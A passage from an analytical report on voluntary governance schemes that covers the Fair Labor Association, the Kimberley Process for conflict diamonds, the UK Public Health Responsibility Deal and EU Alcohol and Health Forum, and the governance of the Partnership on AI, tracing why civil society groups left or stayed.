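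The FLA also had less success in correcting the union rights violations it did find. By its own figures for 2007 to 2010, it fully or partly resolved 38.5% of them, compared with an average of 72% in other areas. Auditors usually recommended a written policy or training, which does little to stop an employer who is deliberately breaking a union.

The study has some weaknesses. Complaints come from workers who already have a grievance, often with help from activists, so a higher share of union cases is unsurprising. This also affects Anner's finding that the WRC was six times as likely as the FLA to detect such violations, since the WRC often went where workers had complained. The WRC also carried out only 56 investigations in the period. Country ratings describe whole economies, not the particular export factories the FLA inspected. But none of this easily explains why the auditors found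 nothing in Guatemala over nine years.

A case in Honduras shows how an inspection could miss a violation. In October 2008, Russell Athletic announced during a dispute with the union that it would close a factory there. The FLA's auditors found no proof "beyond a shadow of doubt" of hostility to the union. They had interviewed many workers in groups inside the factory, and a manager was outside the door for part of that time. An ILO consultant then concluded that the union's presence was a significant reason for the closure. The FLA still accepted the company's economic explanation.

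The FLA changed its position only after a student campaign led about 110 universities to end or not renew their contracts with Russell, a financial penalty that the FLA's auditors could not impose. Yanz was also pressing for action on the board. The FLA placed Russell under review, and the company reopened the factory and recognised the union.

Anner attributes the FLA's weakness on union rights largely to company influence and the absence of unions. The evidence fits this explanation, but he could not observe an FLA with unions on its board. Even with unions there, companies would still have paid much of the budget and could still have blocked new rules, so unions might have improved the investigations without winning stronger obligations for companies.

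### Both bodies since then

The first public report of the Fair Labor Association (FLA), the *2003 Annual Public Report*, covered seven companies with more than 2,000 supplier factories. By 2011 the FLA included about 65 companies and more than 200 colleges and universities, according to Anner, but had no unions on its board. The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, was still hostile to the FLA in 2013. That year it published *Responsibility Outsourced*, which included the Russell and Foxconn cases in what its subtitle called twenty years of failure to protect workers.

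The FLA was still active in August 2026, when it was preparing guidance on how brands' buying practices affect workers (Abdulla, 2026, *FLA to issue new guidance on responsible purchasing practices*). It also accredits companies after reviewing how they monitor and correct conditions at their suppliers. One is the Californian clothing maker Next Level Apparel, which uses 15 factories in seven countries, according to *Next Level Apparel gains Fair Labor Accreditation* in Images magazine.

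The WRC has also lasted, although it works mainly on university clothing. FIDH's *Worker Rights Consortium*, a profile by an international human rights federation, counted more than 150 affiliated universities, colleges and high schools in 2021. These membership figures are too old to show which body has more affiliated universities in 2026.

On its *Living wage* page, the Fair Labor Association (FLA) describes pay that covers basic needs as both a right under its code and a vision for the future. In September 2026 the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of unions and labour groups, reported that workers producing for the world's largest fashion brands still could not make ends meet. Its finding concerns the largest brands in general, not FLA members specifically.

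## The Kimberley Process for conflict diamonds, from 2003

The Kimberley Process is an agreement among governments to stop the trade in conflict diamonds, which are rough (uncut) diamonds that rebels sell to pay for wars against legitimate governments. It followed the civil wars of the 1990s in Angola, Sierra Leone and Liberia. Global Witness, a London campaign group, exposed the trade in 1998, and Partnership Africa Canada, which later renamed itself IMPACT, reported on Sierra Leone in 2000. Both groups helped create the scheme, which began in 2003, but Global Witness gave up on it and left in 2011, and IMPACT did the same in 2017. Governments were still running the scheme in December 2026, with more member countries than when Global Witness left.

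### Certificates, borders and vetoes

The exporting country's government must control rough diamonds within its borders, inspect each shipment and issue a certificate for it. The Kimberley Process's *Kimberly Process certification* (2017), a copy of the founding text, describes the certificate as a forgery-resistant document that identifies the shipment as compliant. Officials in the importing country check the certificate when the shipment arrives. Members may trade rough diamonds only with other members.

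The certificate is only as reliable as the controls behind it. According to the Kimberley Process's *Find answers to the big challenges we face*, the scheme relies on administrative controls because scientists have not agreed on the best way to tell where a stone comes from. If smugglers bring diamonds into a member country and mix them with local ones, officials there may certify the whole parcel.

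No treaty requires a country to join the Kimberley Process, but a government that applies must submit a draft of the law that will carry out the scheme, as the Process's *Admission of new Participants* explains. The European Union passed its own regulation in 2002. A diamond dealer in Antwerp therefore has to obey the rules, whereas a company can choose whether to adopt NTIA's facial recognition text.

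In 2003, governments agreed to check one another through peer review. Members submit annual reports and receive visits from review teams. The World Diamond Council's *Digging Down into the Kimberley Process* notes that observers from industry and civil society take part. The council represents the industry, and a coalition of advocacy groups represents civil society. Observers can speak and join working groups, but only governments make decisions.

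Member governments decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. If they cannot agree, the founding text, annexed to the EU regulation as *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), requires only that the chair hold consultations. *Paddles for Kimberley* (2010), a reform proposal, explains that consensus mattered at the start because the scheme needed all the major producing, trading and processing countries. A ban on trade with outsiders would have achieved little if half the buyers had not joined. The same rule later allowed any member to block a reform, or a penalty against an ally.

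### Marange and the departure of Global Witness

The Zimbabwean army seized the Marange diamond fields in 2008 and killed around 200 miners, according to Global Witness. Because the killers were soldiers and not rebels, the diamonds did not meet the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds. Members nevertheless banned trade in Marange stones in 2009. In June 2011 the scheme's chairman approved sales by two companies there, and the civil society coalition walked out of a meeting in Kinshasa. It boycotted the next annual meeting of all members, where governments endorsed the exports.

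Global Witness resigned as an observer on 5 December 2011. It said the scheme had failed to stop conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire, act on years of rule-breaking by Venezuela, or prevent diamonds from funding violence in Zimbabwe. Its founding director, Charmian Gooch, gave fuller reasons in a statement reprinted in Mines and Communities' *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme* (2011). She conceded that the scheme had done "much that is useful", but argued that governments would not hold each other to account. She concluded that voluntary schemes could not work while companies and countries competed for minerals, and wanted laws requiring independent audits of companies' supply chains.

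Gooch's criticism of the scheme as voluntary makes sense if it is about the governments, even though more than 75 countries had written the scheme into law. A dealer who imports diamonds without a certificate breaks the law, but a government that certifies smuggled stones answers only to other governments, any of which can protect it.

Eli Izhakoff, president of the World Diamond Council, replied that the scheme was imperfect but that "you cannot contribute to the process if you are no longer engaged". The council pointed out that Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela were both under suspension, and that only the Marange operations that had demonstrated compliance could export. Suspension is a real sanction, so this answers part of the complaint, but it does not address the killings, because a mine could comply with every certificate rule while soldiers attacked people nearby.

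Ian Smillie, a veteran of the conflict diamond campaign, had left the process in 2009. Writing two days after Global Witness resigned, he called its critique "99% accurate" and gave the example of Venezuela. In 2006 it became clear that smugglers were taking all of the country's diamonds abroad. Members argued about this and then accepted Venezuela's assurance that mining would stop. Smillie still believed that the scheme could work if the industry demanded reform.

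The remaining coalition members agreed and issued their demands the same week. They wanted human rights in the rules, independent monitoring, graduated penalties, public monitoring reports and an end to the veto. They also proposed a parallel body that would award a higher "Triple-A" rating to cleaner diamonds. The obstacle was that ending the veto itself required consensus.

### IMPACT's departure in 2017

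IMPACT announced its withdrawal at the Brisbane plenary on 14 December 2017, at the end of a year that members had set aside for reform. Its director, Joanne Lebert, told the delegates, "Consumers are being sold something that is not real." She argued that governments' internal controls did not provide the evidence needed to show that a diamond was clean (IMPACT, 2017).

IMPACT had its own evidence for this. Members had suspended the Central African Republic after rebels took power there in 2013. According to IMPACT's *Founding civil society member announces it is leaving Kimberley Process* (2017), its 2016 research showed that the country's diamonds were still entering the legal trade through Cameroon. This is stronger evidence against the scheme than Marange, since the founders intended the scheme to keep diamonds from rebel conflicts out of the market.

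The organisation also complained of growing tolerance for personal attacks on civil society members. Civil society groups had already boycotted the scheme's chair, the United Arab Emirates, in 2016 over trading practices that they said let conflict diamonds into the supply chain.

Chadwick and Cornish (2018) reported in *Can the EU revive a troubled scheme against conflict diamonds?* that members claimed to prevent 99.8% of the trade in conflict diamonds. Lebert called the figure misleading because the definition of conflict diamonds was so narrow. For example, if 1,000 stones funded violence, and rebels sold 100 of them and soldiers sold the rest, a scheme that stopped only the rebels' stones could claim complete success while the other 900 were traded with valid certificates. Even under the narrow definition, the figure is hard to verify because nobody can count the diamonds that smugglers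 hide.

### The groups that stayed

Ten civil society groups remained in January 2018, nine of them African and one Belgian. Lebert said they were equally dissatisfied and thought IMPACT's exit "could open the floodgates". The Belgian group, the International Peace Information Service (IPIS), was reconsidering its position. But the coalition stayed together. Nine groups met in Antwerp that February and chose the Zimbabwe Environmental Law Association to replace IMPACT as its coordinator. Their statement (Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, 2018) defined the coalition's core mandate as defending communities affected by diamond mining.

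The civil society coalition considered leaving again after another reform cycle failed in 2019. In March 2020 it said it could "no longer justify" its engagement in such an insular process, but it decided to stay while doing more of its work elsewhere. Hans Merket of IPIS gave the scheme's "huge unexploited potential" as the main reason for staying. It was the only forum that brought together all the countries in the diamond trade with industry and civil society.

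Global Witness had made the opposite decision. Its campaigner Michael Gibb told Chadwick and Cornish that a group with limited resources achieved little for its effort by trying to reform an institution that did not want reform. Both decisions were reasonable. Global Witness, based in London, could press for supply chain laws in Brussels, and consumers already knew its name. For a small group in Cameroon or Sierra Leone, a Kimberley meeting was probably a rare chance to confront its own government in front of foreign officials and buyers.

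By staying, the coalition risked giving the scheme credibility it did not deserve. Franziska Bieri, who has written a book on the process, told Chadwick and Cornish that without advocacy groups it would look like a "farce". She doubted that the smaller groups could replace the expertise of Global Witness and IMPACT without government funding. The coalition limited the risk by publicly criticising the scheme at the scheme's own meetings, year after year. It also kept working with those who had left. IMPACT, IPIS and the coalition all put their names to IPIS's *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer*, which calls for independent supply chain audits backed by regulation.

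### Four attempts at a new definition

Governments tried and failed to widen the definition of conflict diamonds in 2019, 2022, 2025 and 2026. The industry's representative in 2019 said that year's attempt seemed close to success. In 2022 his successor told delegates that failure was "not an option", according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine that February made agreement harder. Russia produces nearly a third of the world's diamonds and owns 33% of Alrosa, the largest mining company, according to TRT World's *Kimberley process*. Ukraine asked members to examine whether diamond sales were funding the war, and Russia refused. In 2023 the plenary ended without an agreed communiqué for the first time. In its *Statement following the 22nd Kimberley Process Plenary on conflict diamonds* (2025), Global Affairs Canada complained that by November 2025 Russia had blocked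 the discussion for four years in a row.

The 2025 plenary in Dubai considered a draft definition of conflict diamonds backed by African producers. It covered militias, mercenaries, criminal networks and private security companies, but not armies or police. It also added "systematic or widespread violence" to the conduct that could make a diamond a conflict diamond. The table compares the draft with the existing definition and with what the EU and the civil society coalition wanted.

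| Who commits the violence | Definition since 2003 | Draft of 2025 | EU and coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebels fighting a government | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Militias, mercenaries and criminal networks | Only as allies of rebels | Covered | Covered |
| Private security companies | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Armies and police | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The EU, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine rejected the draft because it left out state forces, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025). African producers replied that naming state forces would infringe their sovereignty. The scheme's chair, Ahmed bin Sulayem, said 30 countries had endorsed the draft, including every African country present, and asked why a small minority should deny Africa the victory. Merket thought the attempt was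 hopeless from the start because the EU would never accept a new definition under which Russian diamonds still counted as conflict-free.

Jaff Bamenjo, the coalition's coordinator, also opposed the draft, which he thought lowered standards. Rejecting it meant forgoing coverage of mercenaries and private guards, and IMPACT had complained in 2017 that the definition ignored private security firms. But the draft would not have covered Marange, the case that led Global Witness to leave, and an exemption for soldiers might have been harder to remove once written into a new text. The coalition had no veto, so its opposition did not decide the outcome.

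In its closing speech, *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025), the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition denied that one bloc was to blame and said "vetoes came from all sides". It added that even under a better definition, members would have to agree by consensus that particular diamonds were conflict diamonds, and someone would veto that too. So the fight over wording may have mattered less than the participants' efforts suggest.

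The Dubai meeting also failed to produce a communiqué or choose a chair for 2026. The United States did not attend, even online. India later took the chair, and the next plenary opened in New Delhi on 30 November 2026. Ronnie VanderLinden, the new president of the World Diamond Council, told members they did not need another three years of discussion and asked them to settle the definition that week.

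Asianet Newsable's *Kimberley Process Plenary Meeting Concludes with Key Institutional Decisions* (2026) lists four decisions, all administrative, none of which changed which diamonds the scheme would stop. Members agreed how to fund the secretariat from 2027 to 2029, approved its 2027 budget, arranged for continuity when there is no vice-chair, and chose Armenia to chair the scheme in 2028, after Ghana. These decisions were useful after the trouble over the chair in Dubai, and they made the scheme more likely to continue.

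### Whether the market keeps states in

The scheme did well on every measure of durability used for the other codes except the strength of its rules. Membership grew from more than 75 countries in 2011 to 86 in 2026, counting each EU state separately. Members traded almost $14 billion worth of rough diamonds under its certificates in 2015, four years after Global Witness left. According to the Kimberley Process, Uzbekistan joined in November 2024, and the Central African Republic returned after a ban of about a decade.

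The simplest explanation is that a state that leaves loses its legal market. The loss grows with each new member, because fewer buyers remain outside. An advocacy group's departure doesn't change this, because customs officers in Antwerp or Mumbai still demand a certificate and the mining country still needs buyers. This incentive would also explain why Russia and Ukraine both stayed in the scheme during their war.

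The evidence fits this explanation but cannot fully confirm it. Governments may also stay to maintain consumer confidence, which the African producers' association considers an important benefit of membership. The legal market matters less where smuggling is easy. A suspended government loses official exports and taxes, but its traders may carry on through a neighbouring country. The Central African Republic's suspension did not keep its stones out of the trade, and all of Venezuela's diamonds were leaving illegally while it was still a member. Botswana has much more to lose from suspension because its large mines can hardly hide their output.

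The veto is an equally important reason to stay, because it lets a country block reforms that would cost it money. As a hypothetical example, suppose a country sells rough diamonds worth 100 a year and could get only 70 for them from smugglers outside the scheme. Leaving would cost it 30 a year. If members could adopt reforms by majority vote, they could impose rules costing the country up to 30 a year before it preferred to leave. With a veto, it can refuse a reform that would cost it only 5 and still keep its market. The scheme can therefore give members a strong reason to stay while requiring very little of them.

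Trade law therefore solved the adoption problem that ruined Do Not Track, but it did not give civil society much influence. No government risked losing its market when Global Witness and IMPACT threatened to leave. The groups could damage the reputation of diamonds, but that mattered more to jewellers and mining companies than to the governments that held vetoes. By 2018 the industry supported many of the reforms that advocates wanted, including a wider definition of conflict diamonds, but could not get them adopted either.

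### Whether the scheme lost its purpose

Critics argue that the scheme's long life conceals its failure. Ellah Muchemwa, director of the African producers' association, told JCK that there are fewer rebel movements than there were 20 years ago. If so, a definition based on rebels covers a shrinking share of diamond-related violence. Mukasiri Sibanda, speaking for the coalition in 2020, asked when the scheme had ever prevented a conflict.

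That question is a little unfair, because cutting off money for rebels can shorten a war or make the next one harder to finance, and prevented wars are hard to observe. Smillie, one of the scheme's harshest critics, called it "a remarkable initiative" and thought it had shown other industries what was possible. But Gooch noted that the wars of the 1990s ended for a range of reasons, so their end does not prove that the certificates worked.

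The checks meant to keep the certificates accurate are a better test. In 2025 the coalition said that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a review visit, that others had filed no annual report, and that many visits had become "tick-box" exercises. Prokerala's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026) reported that the monitoring group finalised six visit reports that year and that members submitted 54 annual reports. There were 60 members, counting the EU as one. But the reports may contain false figures, and Smillie had complained in 2011 that some countries' statistics made no sense.

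His complaint also makes it hard to blame the departures for the scheme's weakness. The poor reviews, narrow definition and veto all predated Global Witness's departure and were among its reasons for leaving. Losing two experienced investigators probably weakened the reviews further, although even well-informed observers could only report problems, which governments were free to ignore.

Suspension can also harm the people it is meant to protect. The coalition concluded from the Central African Republic's experience that an embargo without other measures encourages smuggling and violence. *Without real, transformative change, KP reform cycle risks joining long list*, by RELUFA, the Cameroonian group that Bamenjo heads, describes devastating poverty in the republic's mining areas and an embargo that failed to change conditions there.

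Governments agreed in 2003 to stop rebels from selling diamonds, but they never agreed to stop their own armies from doing so. The critics are right that the scheme no longer deals with most of the violence that worries them, but its purpose was always this narrow. The case against it is strongest where it failed at its original task, as in the Central African Republic, and where sellers present its certificate as proof that a diamond has harmed nobody.

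## Alcohol and food pledges in Britain and the European Union, 2007 to 2015

The British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in March 2011, a set of voluntary pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work for organisations in England, mostly companies. Six health bodies refused to sign just before the launch, and most of the health bodies still in the alcohol talks left in July 2013. The Deal nevertheless had 753 signatories by January 2015. The government also funded independent researchers to judge whether the pledges changed anything, so the Deal's effects are much better documented than those of the NTIA codes.

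### How companies chose their pledges

In 2008 Andrew Lansley, then the Conservative Party's health spokesman, convened a commission of food, alcohol, retail and fitness companies to propose responses to obesity and heavy drinking. *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England* (Hawkins and McCambridge, 2019) reports that a Unilever executive chaired the commission and that the company provided its premises and secretariat. Lansley became health secretary in 2010 and turned the commission's approach into the Public Health Responsibility Deal.

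The Department of Health ran four networks, one for each subject, which drew up the pledges. An organisation that joined accepted five general commitments, such as encouraging a healthier diet, and then chose which pledges to sign. A supermarket could therefore sign the pledge on labels but not the one on advertising. Each organisation wrote a delivery plan for every pledge it signed and reported its progress every spring. The department published the plans and reports online.

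The alcohol pledges included labelling more than 80% of products with their unit content (a British unit is 10 millilitres of pure alcohol), drinking guidelines and a pregnancy warning by December 2013. Signatories could also promise to keep alcohol posters at least 100 metres from schools, or to check the age of young-looking customers. Under the food pledges, chains such as McDonald's and KFC agreed to put calorie counts on menus.

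Companies faced no sanction for missing a pledge or for staying out of the Deal. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* that some business participants disliked the lack of sanctions, because competitors could benefit from the Deal without doing anything. Some food companies told the press they would prefer regulation for the same reason.

Companies and their trade associations held 16 of the 21 seats in the group that oversaw the Deal, and 11 of the 15 in the alcohol network. The first count dates from September 2013, after the health groups had walked out, so their absence may partly explain it. But one health representative told Hawkins and McCambridge that the government and the industry had settled the framework of the pledges before the health groups arrived. Another said officials had forbidden any discussion of price.

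Disagreements among the companies also limited what the network could agree on. Some cider makers sold three-litre plastic bottles containing 22 units and did not want to print that number on them. The network therefore agreed on unit labels for cider cans but not for bottles.

### The refusals of March 2011

The department asked organisations to sign by 7 March 2011. Six that had taken part in the alcohol talks declined: the Royal College of Physicians, the British Medical Association, the British Liver Trust, the British Association for the Study of the Liver, the Institute of Alcohol Studies and the charity Alcohol Concern. In a joint statement in the Royal College of Physicians' *Key health organisations do not sign responsibility deal*, they objected that nobody could measure the pledges or tell what would count as success. They also said the network had not considered their proposals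 for health warnings on all drinks and for bans on advertising based on price and on alcohol advertisements at films for under-18s.

The six also asked what the government would do if the pledges had not worked after 12 months, and wanted it to commit to considering regulation. Don Shenker of Alcohol Concern called the Deal "all carrot and no stick". BBC News' *More groups reject health deal as pledges are unveiled* reported that Diabetes UK and the British Heart Foundation had also refused to sign, and that the first signatories included more than 170 companies but only three health groups.

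Lansley defended partnership on the grounds that it could bring "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". *Comparative institutional analysis for public health* records that he also argued that companies could reach people in ways that other organisations could not. The first argument is reasonable where a company can make a change cheaply and a law would take years. The government added on its page *Public health responsibility deal* (2011) that the pledges were "not intended to replace Government action". But at the launch, according to Lechmere in *UK companies endorse government health plans*, Lansley said that better labelling and information would eliminate the need for tough regulation. These two statements were hard to reconcile, and the health groups had reason to worry about which one described the policy.

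The Deal had become the main channel between health groups and ministers, and one campaigner told Hawkins and McCambridge that groups that refused to join had no regular contact with the government. These groups asked for a separate forum without the industry but did not get one. Other health groups joined despite their doubts, partly because they understood that cooperation would help to produce a good alcohol strategy. Nick Sheron, a liver specialist who had spoken for one of the six bodies in 2011, became co-chair of the alcohol network in November 2012.

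### Minimum pricing and the departures of 2013

The health groups most wanted minimum unit pricing, which makes it illegal to sell alcohol below a set price per unit and mainly affects the cheapest strong drinks. The government's alcohol strategy promised in March 2012 to introduce it in England, but ministers dropped the plan on 17 July 2013. The minister Jeremy Browne said there was not enough "concrete evidence" that it would tackle binge drinking without affecting responsible drinkers, according to The MJ's *Brum chiefs withdraw support for public health deal*.

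EUCAM's *Health advisors resign in reaction to UK Governments scrapping minimum pricing* (2013) reported that Cancer Research UK, the Faculty of Public Health and the UK Health Forum then left the alcohol network, and that Sheron resigned as co-chair. Hawkins and McCambridge say that Alcohol Research UK also left, but EUCAM mentions it only as a critic of the decision. The Faculty had announced its exit the weekend before, according to a Guardian report preserved by News Sniffer. It left all four networks, partly in protest against the postponement of plain cigarette packaging.

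Birmingham City Council and the Association of Directors of Public Health, which represented 98% of the country's public health directors, then withdrew too. The only health organisations left in the alcohol network were the charities Addaction and Mentor UK, both of which had financial ties to the alcohol industry.

The companies could fairly object that neither decision was part of the Deal, which did not cover tobacco and had excluded alcohol pricing from the start. No pledge they had broken by July 2013 explained the walkout. But the drinks industry had opposed minimum pricing, and the health groups had accepted weak pledges on the understanding that stronger government measures would accompany them. Once the government withdrew the main measure, the groups had little reason to keep endorsing the pledges.

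The second walkout secured a separate forum, which the first had not. The campaigner who described the request for the forum said the government granted it only after all the health groups had resigned. While some stayed, ministers could cite them as evidence that the health sector supported the Deal. This is one participant's recollection five years later, but it is plausible. The groups did not get minimum pricing, which England still lacked in 2019, a year after Scotland had introduced it.

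### Could the pledges work, and did they add anything?

Cécile Knai, Mark Petticrew and their colleagues at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine evaluated the Deal. The Department of Health funded their work but had no say in the findings. They asked whether the promised actions were likely to improve health, and whether companies would have taken them anyway.

In *Are the Public Health Responsibility Deal alcohol pledges likely to improve public health?*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) examined the pledges on labels, under-age sales, advertising and unit reduction. They gathered 14 reviews of earlier research and graded the strength of each. They also placed each promised action on the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' ladder, which runs from doing nothing, through informing people, to removing their choices. About 60% of the actions only provided information.

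The reviews matter more than the ladder, because a measure can rank low on the ladder and still work. They indicated that unit labels help people judge how strong a drink is, but that guidelines and pregnancy warnings on labels are unlikely to change how much people drink. Enforcing a minimum age was the clearest exception, with good evidence that it works. The evidence was strongest for making alcohol more expensive and harder to obtain, but the pledges did little of either. According to the 2018 paper, the food pledges had a similar gap because they left out higher prices, limits on marketing and cuts in sugar.

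The second question is about additionality, the evaluators' term for the difference an agreement makes compared with what would have happened without it. Every large English company could join the Deal, so the researchers had no comparison group. In a separate 2015 paper, *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues instead read the delivery plans for the same four pledges. Two researchers rated each plan independently and compared their ratings, and a third settled disagreements. The examples in the table paraphrase ones the researchers invented to explain their scale.

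| Judgement | Example of a plan | Actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely result of the Deal | We will develop new low-alcohol drinks to remove 30 million units | 49 | 11% |
| Possible result | All our wines and 70% of our beers carry the label, and the rest will by December | 104 | 24% |
| Already happening or unrelated | Our products have met this standard since 2007 | 279 | 65% |

The figure in the last row is high because the alcohol industry had already agreed with the government in 2007 to put much the same information on labels. The schemes for checking customers' ages were also older than the Deal. A participant in one of the company case studies told the researchers that "the pledges we took were ones we were already delivering".

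The unit-reduction pledge appeared the most effective at prompting companies to act. The researchers judged that the Deal had probably prompted action by 36% of the pledge's signatories and possibly by another 43%. The pledge had only 32 signatories, compared with 92 for labelling, but they included major producers and retailers. Counting each action equally understates the Deal's possible effect, because a change by a large brewer reaches far more drinkers than one by a small pub company.

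In the other networks, the researchers credited the Deal with 26% of actions on food, 15% on physical activity and 7% on health at work. All these figures rest on judgements about what companies wrote in their plans, which the researchers took at face value. This favoured the Deal, because companies had good reason to present routine work as new. But the method would have missed any old programme that a company continued only because of its pledge.

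These results help explain how the Deal kept attracting companies after losing most of its health groups. A company that pledges to continue an existing practice has to change almost nothing, so even a small gain in reputation makes the pledge worth signing. Fewer companies signed firmer pledges. According to Movendi International's *Dead on Arrival?*, only eight signed the pledge ruling out single-serve cans of fizzy drinks with more than four units of alcohol, although many signatories already did not sell such cans.

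The weak monitoring predated the walkout of 2013. In April 2012 companies had to give figures in answer to ten questions on the form for the labelling pledge, but a year later they had only to describe their progress. This change came three months before the departures, and the six refusers had complained about measurement in 2011. Reporting got worse after the walkout. Among the companies whose plans showed some sign of going beyond what they would have done anyway, the share that filed a report fell from 92% in 2013 to 75% in 2014, and 14% of the 2014 reports repeated the previous year's text. The health groups' absence may have contributed, but companies also tend to lose interest in reporting that has no consequences.

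### The billion units

In March 2012, 33 producers, retailers and trade organisations promised to remove a billion units of alcohol a year from the British market by December 2015, mainly by offering weaker drinks. The government announced the pledge on the same day as the strategy in which it promised minimum pricing.

The official estimates of progress changed quickly. In April 2014 the government said the industry was a quarter of the way to its target, according to Gornall (2014) in *Is the billion unit pledge just window dressing?*. Shortly before Christmas it announced, based on updated figures from the tax authority HMRC, that the industry had removed 1.3 billion units and met the target two years early.

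In *UK alcohol industry's 'billion units pledge'*, Holmes, Angus and Meier (2015) of the University of Sheffield asked the government to withdraw the report behind this claim. They found that a change in how HMRC recorded beer data might account for up to 870 million of the units, according to The Grocer, a trade magazine. If it accounted for all 870 million, about 430 million would remain, less than half the target.

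They also questioned the assumption that people drink the same volume when their drink becomes weaker, according to The Spirits Business. For example, 100 million litres of beer at 5% alcohol contain 500 million units. If the brewer lowers the strength to 4.8%, the same volume contains 480 million units, and the official method would count 20 million as removed. But if customers drink about 4% more beer, they consume as much alcohol as before.

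New products raise a similar problem, because a new low-alcohol beer reduces the units of alcohol sold only if people buy it instead of a stronger drink. If they buy it as well, it adds units. Of the 18 companies that the London researchers followed on this pledge in 2014, ten reported launching weaker drinks and only five reported taking alcohol out of existing ones.

The pledge may still have had some effect, since even the lowest figure from the Sheffield critique allows for a real reduction, and lowering the strength of a popular beer may work without any decision by drinkers. But the critique shows that the government could not know whether the industry had met its target. According to a BMJ blog post, the industry's part in reporting the data had already worried health members and contributed to several resignations from the Deal and its monitoring group. Those who left could no longer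 check the figures as members, although the Sheffield researchers found the flaws without being part of the Deal.

### How the Deal ended

The alcohol network kept meeting during 2014 in the hope that the health groups would return. They did not, and the government disbanded the network in 2015 with little publicity. Hawkins and McCambridge believe the 2013 departures had "fatally wounded" it. The rest of the Deal seems to have faded gradually, since the London researchers still found 776 organisations listed as partners in May 2017.

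Other events could also explain the timing. Lansley, the Deal's main sponsor, had ceased to be health secretary before the walkout. The London team published its alcohol findings in March 2015, and the coalition government that had created the Deal left office after the election that May. Weak results alone are an unlikely cause, because ministers had just announced that the industry had beaten its best-known target. The withdrawals probably deprived the alcohol network of its purpose as a partnership, and the change of government then made it easy to drop. But the network lasted more than a year with hardly any health groups, which suggests that their departure alone was not enough to end it.

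Ministers and officials still believed in partnership with industry. In September 2018, Public Health England, a government agency, announced a joint campaign with Drinkaware, an alcohol education charity funded by the drinks industry.

### The EU Alcohol and Health Forum

The European Commission launched the Alcohol and Health Forum on 7 June 2007 to help carry out the EU's alcohol strategy. The Commission chaired the Forum's meetings, where drinks companies and health groups shared ways of reducing harm. The strategy expired in 2012 and was not replaced, but the Forum continued.

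On 22 May 2015 the health commissioner, Vytenis Andriukaitis, said he had no plans for a new alcohol strategy and would deal with alcohol as one of several causes of chronic disease. On 2 June more than 20 health bodies resigned from the Alcohol and Health Forum, including Eurocare, an alliance of alcohol policy groups, and the Standing Committee of European Doctors. The European Public Health Alliance, which also left, published their reasons in *NGOs Resign from Alcohol and Health Forum* (2015). They argued that a plan for chronic disease would miss harm to people other than the drinker, such as drink-driving and domestic abuse. They had also seen no evidence that the Forum improved health, and the commissioner had refused them a separate forum without the industry. Ian Gilmore, who chaired the Forum's science group, had defended the Royal College of Physicians' refusal to sign the British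 alcohol pledges four years earlier.

BeverageDaily's *Public health NGOs resign from EU alcohol and health forum* (2015) reported that industry bodies defended the Forum's record. A representative of spiritsEUROPE, a trade association, later said the health groups had left because the Forum concentrated on practical results instead of policy debate, according to EU Reporter's *On public health, why is the #EC silencing NGOs?*, an opinion article. She was partly right, since the groups did want a policy that only governments could make, but they also denied that the Forum had produced results.

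The resignations attracted political support. On 19 June ministers from 20 countries backed a Slovenian call for a new EU alcohol policy. According to EPHA, members of the European Parliament questioned whether the Forum was worth its public money and suggested renaming it the "Alcohol Industry Forum". No new strategy followed. In its 2021 cancer plan, the Commission promised health warnings on alcohol labels by the end of 2023. In spring 2026 a parliamentary committee was still urging the Commission, in a draft report, to propose them (Vinetur, *European Parliament committee presses for mandatory health warnings on alcohol labels*, 2026).

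The Commission later tried and failed to persuade the health groups to return. As of June 2021, the Forum had not met since the groups left, according to *Relaunch of the European Alcohol and Health Forum*, a question from ten members of the Parliament (Maxová, Hautala and colleagues, 2021).

The health groups' withdrawal did more to end the Forum than to end the Responsibility Deal. The Forum existed to bring health groups and industry together, and the Commission could hardly convene it with only one side. The Commission wanted to revive the Forum, so weak results do not explain why it stopped. A change of leadership is also a poor explanation, since the strategy had lapsed before Andriukaitis took office in 2014. But his refusal to replace the strategy prompted the resignations and left the Forum with no strategy to carry out. If the health groups had stayed, the Forum would probably have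 continued to meet, though with even less to do.

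## Access Now's resignation from the Partnership on AI, 2020

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit organisation where technology companies, advocacy groups, universities and media organisations discuss artificial intelligence and write guidance on it. Access Now, a digital rights group that had refused to endorse NTIA's drone practices in 2016, joined in about 2019 and resigned in October 2020. The Partnership had more than 100 members at the time and more than 150 by July 2026. An organisation of that size can usually lose one member without much effect, so its growth does not show that Access Now was wrong.

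### A forum that binds nobody

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership in September 2016. Apple was missing at first (BetaNews, *Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft create Partnership on AI*), but it became one of the founding funders and took a seat on the board.

In May 2017 the Partnership announced 22 new members, 14 of them non-profits, according to Associations Now's *Partnership AI welcomes new members including 14 nonprofits* (2017). They included EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Human Rights Watch, and the ACLU had joined a few months earlier. EFF, the Center and the ACLU had walked out of the facial recognition talks in 2015, but since they later joined the Partnership, they evidently had no objection in principle to working with technology companies. Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course*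 raised the question of how much influence such groups would have.

The Partnership on AI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. The first board had six of each, with Google and its subsidiary DeepMind sharing a seat. The board approves the overall strategy and admits new members, but directors do not decide what individual projects conclude. Members "collectively contribute, but never individually dictate". By 2020 more than half of the members were non-profits, but this majority gave them no control over what the Partnership published. Its staff wrote the policy papers and rarely disclosed which members had contributed, according to VentureBeat (2020).

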